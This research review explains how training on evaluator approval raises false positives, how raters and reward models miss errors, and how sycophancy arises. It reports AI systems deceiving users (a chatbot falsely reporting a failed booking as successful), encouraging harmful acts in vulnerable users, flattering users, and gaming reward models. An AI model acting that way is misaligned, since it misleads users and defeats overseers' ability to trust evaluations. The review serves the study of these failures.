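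Developers who check an evaluator by having experts label a sample of the starting model's outputs may never see the errors that training will make more common. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose taking the sample from a model already trained against the evaluator, with extra weight on its less likely outputs. They tested the idea on clinical notes and on a sycophancy task. Correcting the evaluator with labels from their proposed sample reduced the problem, while labels from the starting model's outputs left it in place.

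### How far the calculation applies to real training

The result holds for each question separately, but the overall false-positive rate can still fall. Suppose there are two questions, each with one right answer and one wrong answer, which the starting model gives equally often. On question A, the evaluator always accepts the right answer and accepts the wrong one 60% of the time. On question B, it cannot tell the two apart and accepts either 20% of the time. At strength 3, wrong answers to A fall from 50% to 23%, while those to B stay at 50%. The false-positive rate on each question stays the same, but the overall rate drops from 40% to 33% because a smaller share of the remaining errors comes from question A.

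To avoid this, one can compare only the questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training. Each question then has the same weight in both rates, so if the formula holds on every question, the rate in this comparison cannot fall.

Real training only approximates the formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls it an idealised form of reinforcement learning and applies it without training a model, by sampling 8,192 answers to each prompt and reweighting them. Shapira and colleagues say that PPO, an algorithm long used for RLHF, is designed to approximate the formula if it runs for long enough on a sufficiently flexible model. Other methods have further sources of error. According to *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the way the algorithm GRPO handles the penalty does not, in general, match its intended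 objective. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) adds that AI agents are often trained on attempts made by out-of-date copies of the model, and that a common remedy biases the updates.

Training may also stop well short of the ideal mix. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when the rewards for a model's answers to a prompt vary little, the training signal for that prompt almost vanishes. The mix of answers to that prompt will then hardly change in any practical amount of training.

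Any procedure that multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward will raise the average reward of the wrong answers, whether or not the factor is exponential, though the size of the increase depends on the factor. Best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, works this way, and Shapira and colleagues show that the reweighting is exact for this method. In the worked example, best-of-two sampling gives a right answer 64% of the time, a plausible wrong one 20% and an implausible wrong one 16%. The false-positive rate rises from 33% to 49% without any training.

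The example also assumed that the reward was the evaluator's own chance of accepting each answer. In RLHF the reward comes from a reward model, so the proof shows only that the wrong answers will score higher under that model. If people are more likely to accept the wrong answers that it scores highly, the human false-positive rate will also rise. But if the reward model has faults that people don't share, the higher scores may come from errors that nobody would accept, like the barely readable summaries that did well under an automatic scoring formula. The covariance theorem that Shapira and colleagues apply to sycophancy states this condition precisely.

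Finally, the formula assumes that the model can adjust its answers to each question separately. A real model uses the same internal settings for every question, so training on one changes its answers to others. Only experiments can show whether a habit that earned approval in training will appear on a new question, because the formula doesn't cover this.

### Is looking right easier than being right?

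In the worked example, right answers started out twice as common as plausible wrong ones. AI safety researchers have long disputed whether that is realistic. John Wentworth argues that developers who train AI systems to produce research that looks good to human reviewers will mostly get research that fools the reviewers.

Part of the argument compares how many possible ten-page research proposals would convince an expert with how many would also be correct. Correctness is a demanding extra condition, and Wentworth expects it to rule out the overwhelming majority of the convincing proposals. One critic objects that the same comparison applies to human authors, and thinks it is only partly true that almost everything people write to look convincing would be bad. Wentworth answers that people can examine the reasoning that led them to a proposal as well as the finished text, and that an AI system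 could more easily make up a line of reasoning.

The reweighting formula helps to locate the disagreement. After training, the ratio of right answers to plausible wrong ones is:

starting ratio × e^(strength × difference in reward)

This expression depends on how likely the starting model is to produce each kind of proposal, not on how many possible proposals of each kind there are. A model that learned from human writing is not equally likely to produce every possible document, so the counting argument must also assume that convincing wrong answers are much more likely than right ones before approval training begins. That may well be true for problems far beyond the model's ability, but it is unlikely to be true for school arithmetic.

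The difference in reward depends on how well the evaluator can check. Suppose the starting model gives a thousand plausible wrong answers for every right one. If the evaluator accepts right answers only 10 percentage points more often than plausible wrong ones, the strength must reach 69 before the two are equally common. If the difference is 90 points, a strength of 7.7 is enough. So an imperfect evaluator can still be useful, which counts against the strongest version of Wentworth's position, that checking gives no advantage over producing the work until the evaluator is close to perfect. But if the difference is zero, no amount of training improves the ratio of right answers to plausible wrong ones, and if it is negative, training makes it worse. For evaluators who see only part of what a system did, *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail.

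Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Following a mathematical proof, for example, usually takes much less work than finding one. Optimists rely on the idea that checking is easier than doing. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, calls it "a very general principle" in the essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, and applies it to research on making AI systems do what people intend. But a task can be easier to check than to do and still be hard to check. A reviewer who needs a week to find the flaw in a proposal that took a year to write will miss it if given only an afternoon.

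So fooling evaluators who have only a few minutes may well be easier than doing the work, but it may be harder if they have days and well-informed critics to point out holes. The difficulty also depends on the subject. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* expresses the most hope for research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, and less for conceptual work, where neither is available. Cryptography is an intermediate case. Anyone can follow a successful attack on a cipher, but researchers needed decades to learn which attacks to look for.

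One reply to Wentworth on an online forum sensibly argues that the dispute is largely empirical. The answer depends on how hard it is to fool the evaluator, how hard it is to do the task, how hard it is to check the result, and how the model generalises from its training examples. The first three can differ greatly between two tasks given to the same model, so neither side's general principle is enough to determine what will happen on a particular task.

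### What a convincing answer is worth as evidence

For a user, the practical issue is how much to trust an answer because it looks right. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, address this with Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief. A convincing look is evidence that a claim is true only to the extent that true claims look convincing more often than false ones do. The measure is a ratio:

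evidence ratio = chance of looking convincing if true ÷ chance of looking convincing if false

The odds that the claim is true, given that it looks convincing, are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, so the user learns nothing from how convincing the claim looks.

Kamitani and Shirakawa illustrate the ratio with systems that reconstruct what a person is seeing from recordings of brain activity. Modern image generators produce realistic pictures even when the brain data contribute very little. If 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic and so do 90% of spurious ones, the ratio is 1.06, and realism is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. A harder test is to use the reconstruction to pick out the image the person actually saw from 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the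 time, the ratio is 90. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much the ratio depends on its denominator, the rate at which spurious results pass the test. The numerator can vary less because true claims usually look convincing.

If "convincing" means that the evaluator accepts the answer, the denominator of the ratio is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that RLHF raises this rate by rewarding models for looking good to an evaluator. In the worked example, the ratio starts at 0.90 ÷ 0.33, or 2.7. Approval training at strength 3 lowers it to 0.90 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.4, while training on truth leaves it at 2.7.

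The user is still better off after approval training, because accepted answers are right 75% of the time, up from 64% with the starting model. But the evaluator's approval now adds little information. Learning that an answer was accepted raises the chance that it is right only from 68% to 75%, compared with 40% to 64% for the starting model, so most of the user's confidence has to come from knowing how accurate the model is in general. That becomes a problem on hard questions, where the model's general accuracy is a poor guide and users most need a way to tell good answers from bad.

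Kamitani and Shirakawa expect the ratio to approach 1 when the evaluator judges only by appearance and training uses its verdicts as the reward. They compare this to a generative adversarial network, in which one program learns to produce images that a second program cannot distinguish from real ones. They present a ratio of 1 as an ideal limit. In the worked example, the ratio never falls below 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.1, however strong the training, because the evaluator accepts even the most plausible wrong answers a little less often than right ones. The ratio can reach 1 only if the evaluator accepts some wrong answer as often as a right one.

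They mainly recommend measuring the ratio's denominator directly, by running the whole evaluation on cases where the claim is known to be false and counting how many still look convincing. They also advise keeping at least one verifier out of training. Suppose a second reviewer redoes the arithmetic and accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, however plausible the wrong ones look. That reviewer's ratio is 9 both before and after training, because the plausibility that persuaded the first evaluator doesn't affect the second. If the second reviewer shares the first one's blind spots, its ratio will fall too.

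## What human raters and reward models fail to notice

Human raters notice fewer factual errors when a text sounds confident, and reward models favour jargon and vague claims more than people do. Most studies measure these weaknesses without training a model that could exploit them. The main exception is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), in which models kept gaining reward while the measured quality of their answers fell.

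### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are confidently worded and half are hesitant, and two raters each accept 30% of them. The first rater accepts them at random, while the second accepts 50% of the confident ones and 10% of the hesitant ones. The raters look equally reliable, but training against the first leaves the mix of wrong answers unchanged. Under the reweighting formula, training against the second at a strength of 3 raises the confident share of wrong answers from 50% to 77% and the rater's false-positive rate from 30% to 41%.

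Having several people judge each answer tends to cancel out their random mistakes, but not mistakes that come from a shared bias, because the raters will mostly make the same ones.

In RLHF, raters' random mistakes can become systematic. Developers train a reward model on a fixed set of labels, and it may learn some of these mistakes. It will then give the same answer the same wrong score every time, which a model trained on those scores can exploit.

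### Confident wording hides factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in each text. Hosking and colleagues checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

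| Tone | Texts that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Texts that the authors marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive texts contained the most errors, but crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. Even if all their marks were correct, they caught at most about 9% of the faulty assertive texts, compared with up to 57% of the faulty cautious ones. These percentages are rough, because the researchers checked only a sample and acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

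In a separate test, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and another gave the same texts an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Training on such scores would therefore penalize a model more for refusing a reasonable request than for answering it wrongly.

### Length and citations

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 chatbot answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. They compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for the model that wrote them. Of the 12 features they measured, length had the strongest link with ratings. An increase in length of one standard deviation went with a rating 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings went with a rating 1.9 points higher, and refusal language with one 2.1 points lower.

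People also perceived longer answers as more factual. The number of figures and names per hundred words, a crude measure of how much information an answer contains, was almost unrelated to perceived factuality. But Chen and colleagues did not check whether the answers were true, and longer answers may often have been better. The correlation with length would reveal a blind spot only if people also favored longer answers when they were wrong.

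Citations provide a clearer test because we can check whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing two chatbots that could search the web, and used an AI model to check the citations in roughly 800 conversations. In their statistical model of the votes, which also shows only correlation, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so an irrelevant citation was associated with nearly as much approval as a supporting one.

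Experts seem harder to impress. *SciArena* (2025) found that researchers voting on answers to scientific questions on a similar platform had a clear preference for citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from the same platform and found that length made no significant difference to the researchers' votes, and that extra citations slightly reduced an answer's chance of winning.

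Hou and colleagues then gave the same pairs to four AI judges. Two of them, Gemma and Qwen, strongly favored longer answers. Length barely affected the decisions of a third, Skywork, but it marked answers down heavily for having many citations. An instruction meant to counter the length bias left at least 97% of the judges' decisions unchanged. Models trained on different judges' decisions, or on the researchers' own, would therefore learn different habits.

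### Explanations that make wrong answers seem plausible

Chatbots often explain their answers, and an explanation can affect how plausible an answer seems. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against the correct answer, and did the same for one wrong answer. People then rated each answer's plausibility from 1 to 5.

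A supporting argument raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 points on one set of questions and 0.45 on the other. It lowered the average rating of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44, respectively. The paper suggests that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious. Together, the two effects reduced the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers from 1.76 points to 1.03 on the first set and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the second.

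These arguments contained no new evidence, and ordinary people can answer the questions for themselves. Also showing raters the opposing argument partly restored the gap on the second set, to 1.46, but not on the first, where it was 0.97. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with the same questions, so some of the difference may be due to the raters. Palta and colleagues did not train GPT-4o to persuade these raters, so the result shows only that people are susceptible to such arguments.

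*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) examined how evaluators miss errors. Three academics assessed four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts over three rounds. Some prompts asked about things that do not exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. When asked what the charter had changed, Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported a problem.

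Oliveira and colleagues conclude that fluent, well-organised answers invite readers to fill gaps, smooth over contradictions and treat speculation as useful detail. That is plausible, but nobody rated clumsily written versions of the same answers, so the study can't establish that fluency was the cause. The evaluators also disagreed a good deal. For one question about planning a train journey, they gave the lowest, middle and highest possible scores for relevance. With only three evaluators, it is hard to tell a shared blind spot from individual differences.

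### People who did not notice that their choices had been swapped

Raters may not remember, or even have, firm reasons for their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a psychology method called choice blindness. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and chose the better one, as raters do for RLHF. The next page showed them their choice and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page instead presented the answer they had rejected as their choice.

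Participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One person had chosen an answer explaining that people associated Lucifer with Venus, which shines as a bright "star" in the morning. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

The experiment shows that a sensible justification is poor evidence that the rater had a good reason for the choice. It does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because ordinary rating software does not swap people's choices, and participants could see only one of the answers when they wrote their justification. Participants' agreement with the dataset's existing labels is better evidence about the labels themselves. Participants agreed with those labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give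 50%.

To study how unreliable labels affect reward models, Wu then randomly swapped labels in a public dataset. Swapping 10% of them reduced the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for a developer to notice. But the average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers fell much faster. Swapping 16% of the labels halved this difference for a small reward model, and swapping 33% halved it for a larger one.

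Which labels were wrong also mattered. With 30% of the labels swapped, the smaller reward model reversed 40% of its preferences when the swaps were in the closest comparisons, but only 23% when they were in the clearest ones. Human raters probably make most of their mistakes on close comparisons.

Swapping half the labels removed all information about which answer was better. The reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.39, up from 0.16 with clean labels, so random mistakes by raters can give a reward model a systematic bias. The correlation is moderate, though, and not unusual. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports 0.34 for a reward model whose labels had not been deliberately corrupted.

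Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. As the number of candidates grew, the reward model trained with half its labels swapped gave its picks higher scores. The reward model trained on clean labels scored those picks no higher than answers chosen at random. This experiment involved selection without training, and it shows an evaluator's scores rising without any improvement in the answers.

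### What reward models overvalue

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested which features reward models overvalue. They rewrote answers to change mainly one feature at a time, by making them longer, turning prose into lists, or adding jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. Then they compared four reward models' preferences with the majority choice of three people on each pair of answers.

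The reward models disagreed with people in 39% of the comparisons, and in more than half of those involving jargon or vagueness. The models preferred the list in about 90% of cases, but people liked lists too, so the two disagreed less often about them. Averaged across all five features, the correlation between adding more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

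The reward models probably learned some of these preferences from their training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, human labellers had chosen that answer 54% of the time. Those answers may have been better for other reasons, but a reward model can still learn to reward the jargon itself. Vagueness is especially relevant to errors, because a vague claim is harder to prove wrong.

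Presentation can outweigh correctness. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses a test whose hard questions pair a plainly written correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one. An ordinary reward model preferred the correct answer only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the correct answer was the elaborate one, the model preferred it 88% of the time. A correction to the model's training raised its accuracy to 54% when the correct answer was plain, but lowered it to 74% when the correct answer was elaborate. A cruder correction, based only on length, resulted in 72% accuracy for plain correct answers and 46% for elaborate ones, so the model now tended to reject correct answers for being elaborate.

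Bharadwaj and colleagues had more success adding training examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39% to 33%, with little effect on general performance. Neither study trained a chatbot against the reward models, so both show a weakness in those models but not whether a chatbot would learn to exploit it.

### Rising reward and falling quality

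Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, optimised language models against faulty reward models. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised language models against the smaller reward models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling.

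The smaller reward models' scores kept rising. True quality rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the results fitted a simple formula:

true quality gained = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, α measures the early benefit of optimisation, and β measures how quickly the reward model's faults cancel that benefit. Quality peaks when d is α/2β and returns to its starting level when d is twice that. Larger reward models had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, the usual penalty for distance from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve quality at a given distance.

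Gao and colleagues used the shape of the curve to separate random from systematic mistakes. If a reward model's score is true quality plus random noise, and the two vary equally, then choosing high-scoring answers selects partly for quality and partly for noise that happens to raise the score. On average, half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality, so quality still rises. More generally, if the noise is well-behaved, true quality never falls as the score goes up. Measured quality did fall, so they attributed the decline mainly to systematic faults that appear when optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

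For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments they had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Those models were exploiting a specific flaw in the reward model, although the paper gives no figures for this.

Later work explained how the limit depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a much larger model. The achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of either the divergence from the starting model or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. To benefit from doubling the divergence, a developer must therefore square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000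 to a million, and the improvement then grows by only about 41%. The same law held when the labels contained random mistakes.

In both experiments, the model that provided the labels also defined what counted as a good answer, so its labels were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because real labellers sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want. More comparisons can correct a reward model's accidental errors, but if the raters trust a confident tone, more of their comparisons will train the reward model to favour it.

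These studies provide only slight evidence that training exploits people's trust in confident writing. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a chatbot trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality ratings. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. They did not compare Llama 2's errors before and after its training.

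## Sycophancy: errors that match what the user already believes

If a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds "I think the answer is yes", the prompt contains the wrong answer that would please this user. Researchers can therefore add, change or remove the user's opinion and measure how the model's answers change.

### How often agreeable answers beat correct ones

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, tested five chatbots trained with human feedback. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, but when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27% (for Llama 2). The chatbots also often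 accepted users' claims that a poem was by the wrong poet, even though they could name the right one when asked.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether human feedback encouraged sycophancy. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, then used the labels to predict which answer in each pair people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

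The researchers then compared agreeable answers with correct ones on 266 common misconceptions. To make each agreeable answer as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually outscored the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

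The 95% figure overstates the preference for agreement because it compares a short correction with the best of thousands of persuasive answers. The 45% figure is more informative because both answers in that comparison gave reasons.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly repeated users' mistakes and tailored its feedback to their preferences. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

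### When approval training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues explain how training on approval can increase agreement in one case and reduce it in another. They start from the reweighting formula. For a prompt that contains a false belief, each answer counts as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. Then, with Z as in that formula:

change in the share of agreeing answers = covariance of agreement and e^(strength × reward) ÷ Z

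The covariance, taken over the starting model's answers, is positive if agreement and high reward tend to occur together. So training makes the model more sycophantic if agreeing answers are overrepresented among its high-scoring answers, and less sycophantic if corrections are. An equivalent version is easier to use:

change in the share of agreeing answers = p × (1 − p) × (A − C) ÷ Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user, A is the average of e^(strength × reward) over those answers, and C is the same average over corrections.

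Biased raters can make A larger than C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. If raters choose the agreeing answer over a correction 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the reward model learns to score agreement 0.41 points higher. Training at a strength of 3 then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5³, or about 3.4. A model that agreed with the false belief 30% of the time before training would then agree 59% of the time.

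This bias depends on the average of the log-odds, so raters can choose agreement in most comparisons while the reward model still gives it a lower average score. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but choose the correction 98% of the time in the tenth. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the log-odds favoring the correction in the tenth pair are slightly larger than the combined log-odds favoring agreement in the other nine, so the reward model gives corrections the higher average.

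The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training hardly affects a model that is confident of the facts regardless of what the user thinks. In the 60% example, a model that initially agrees 1% of the time would agree only 3.3% of the time after training at strength 3. Stronger training weakens this protection, and at strength 10 the same model would agree 37% of the time.

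Strong training can also reduce agreement where weak training would increase it, because strong training favours the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while a tenth of corrections score 5 and the rest score 0. Corrections then average 0.5, so weak training increases agreement. By a strength of 1, the corrections that score 5 have become so common that agreement is below its starting level.

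Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, without testing it, that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer.

### Measured reward gaps and a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's false belief. For each of thousands of prompts, they instructed a chatbot to write 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The largest reward model did about as badly as the smallest.

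Picking the highest-scoring of several answers from a different chatbot increased sycophancy where agreement scored higher than correction, and reduced it where correction scored higher. The increase grew with the number of answers. That chatbot was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before.

The 30–40% estimate is less secure than the prediction. Telling a model to agree may also make it sound warmer or more assertive, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asked for the chatbot's favourite colour and guessed blue.

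Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = log(A ÷ C) ÷ strength

If C is larger than A, the penalty is zero. In the 60% example, the penalty is 0.41 points, which exactly cancels the reward model's bias and leaves the model agreeing 30% of the time, as it did before training. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of stopping agreement from rising. It does not remove the sycophancy the model had before training.

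They did not try the penalty in training, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. To use it, developers would need to know which prompts contain a false belief and reliably detect agreement. People often imply their opinions, and it can be hard to tell a neutral answer from mild endorsement. A model trained against a faulty detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

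### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

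OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and also changed the model's memory of past conversations and its training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

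People who press the thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy. But the episode is weak evidence for their conjecture, because OpenAI changed several things at once, published no measurements, and described its explanation as an early assessment.

The reasons testing failed are clearer. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the results of its standard behaviour tests generally looked good. OpenAI also tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Like the new reward signal, that trial relied on users' approval, so it was poorly suited to revealing that users were approving of the wrong things. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later described as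 "the wrong call".

OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding sycophancy tests to the launch process. It also promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions.

### Training on feedback from users

Users differ in what they reward, and a model can learn to tell them apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users asked the chatbot for support as if it were a therapist, and some said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few, whose background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded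 encouragement.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else proper advice. On standard tests of sycophancy it scored about the same as before training, probably because the tests did not contain the cues that set off the behaviour. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved its test scores but did little to change how it treated susceptible users.

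In another setting, users did not have to state what they expected. The user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

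Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to exploit a small minority of users who reward bad advice, while its behaviour towards everyone else stays the same. They chose which simulated users would reward bad advice, so their results do not show how common such users are.

### Warmth, validation and corrections that readers miss

Real people also seem to reward validation. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) in which the 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, validating advice about personal conflicts made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They still preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more. Training on their ratings would therefore favour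 advice that left them with a poorer understanding of the situation.

Training a chatbot to be warmer can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot answers in a warmer style, keeping the content as close as possible to the original, and trained five models to imitate them. The share of wrong answers rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points across tests of medical knowledge, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

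As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so further training alone did not cause the warm models' additional errors. All the warm models except the smallest did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

No evaluator rewarded the answers, so this was not approval training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and that models learn both habits from human text. If so, a developer who rewards warmth could make a model agree more with false beliefs, even if no rater favoured a false answer.

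Sometimes a model corrects the user, but the user doesn't notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five languages. The prompts mentioned a false statement in passing, for example when a student asked for search terms to study it. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies, and 29.4% of all replies mixed pushback with praise or confirmation.

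In the same study, 300 people rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading such replies. After an indirect correction, only 28.7% of English speakers' ratings marked the statement as inaccurate, compared with 46.7% after an outright refutation. German speakers gave similar results, but among Chinese speakers, only replies that affirmed the statement first and then corrected it indirectly were reliably helpful. The replies averaged nearly 47 lines, of which the correction took up two or three.

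Users can miss a correction buried in a response, so tests that count any pushback as a success will overestimate how often users learn the truth. Buried corrections also weaken the incentive to be accurate, since users are unlikely to reward a correction they haven't noticed.

### Sycophancy before approval training

If approval training were the only source of sycophancy, models that had not yet been through it would show none. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 versions of open models from five families. Some had only learned to predict text, others had also learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and some of those had then been trained on preferences.

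The first test took multiple-choice questions that the model could answer correctly and put a claim for a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B", before each one. Every raw model shifted towards the wrong answer, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Much of the shift came from simply mentioning an answer, since the neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's statement. Later training usually kept the same ranking of sources, but in three model families it greatly increased the influence of the user's and the professor's claims.

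In the second test, after the model answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Raw models mostly kept their answers. Every model with further training changed its answer more often than its raw version did, including models with only supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced the problem in the Tülu 3 family but increased it in the OLMo 2 family.

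These results rule out approval training as the only cause, and they fit the view of Shapira and colleagues that it can either increase or reduce sycophancy. Approval training could still have had an indirect influence through supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI says its example answers for that stage come from people or existing models, and an existing model may already have learned sycophancy from its own approval training. Yao and colleagues could not identify which part of the training was responsible.

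Their measurements also show why a falling rate of changed answers can be misleading. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim moves it by more than its lead, which is how strongly it preferred the right answer to the suggested one before the claim. If the lead is 2 units before training and a claim moves the model by 3, the answer changes. If training raises the lead to 8 and the effect of the claim to 4, the answer stays the same even though the user now has more influence. Training increased the lead in every model family, by a factor of two to twenty.

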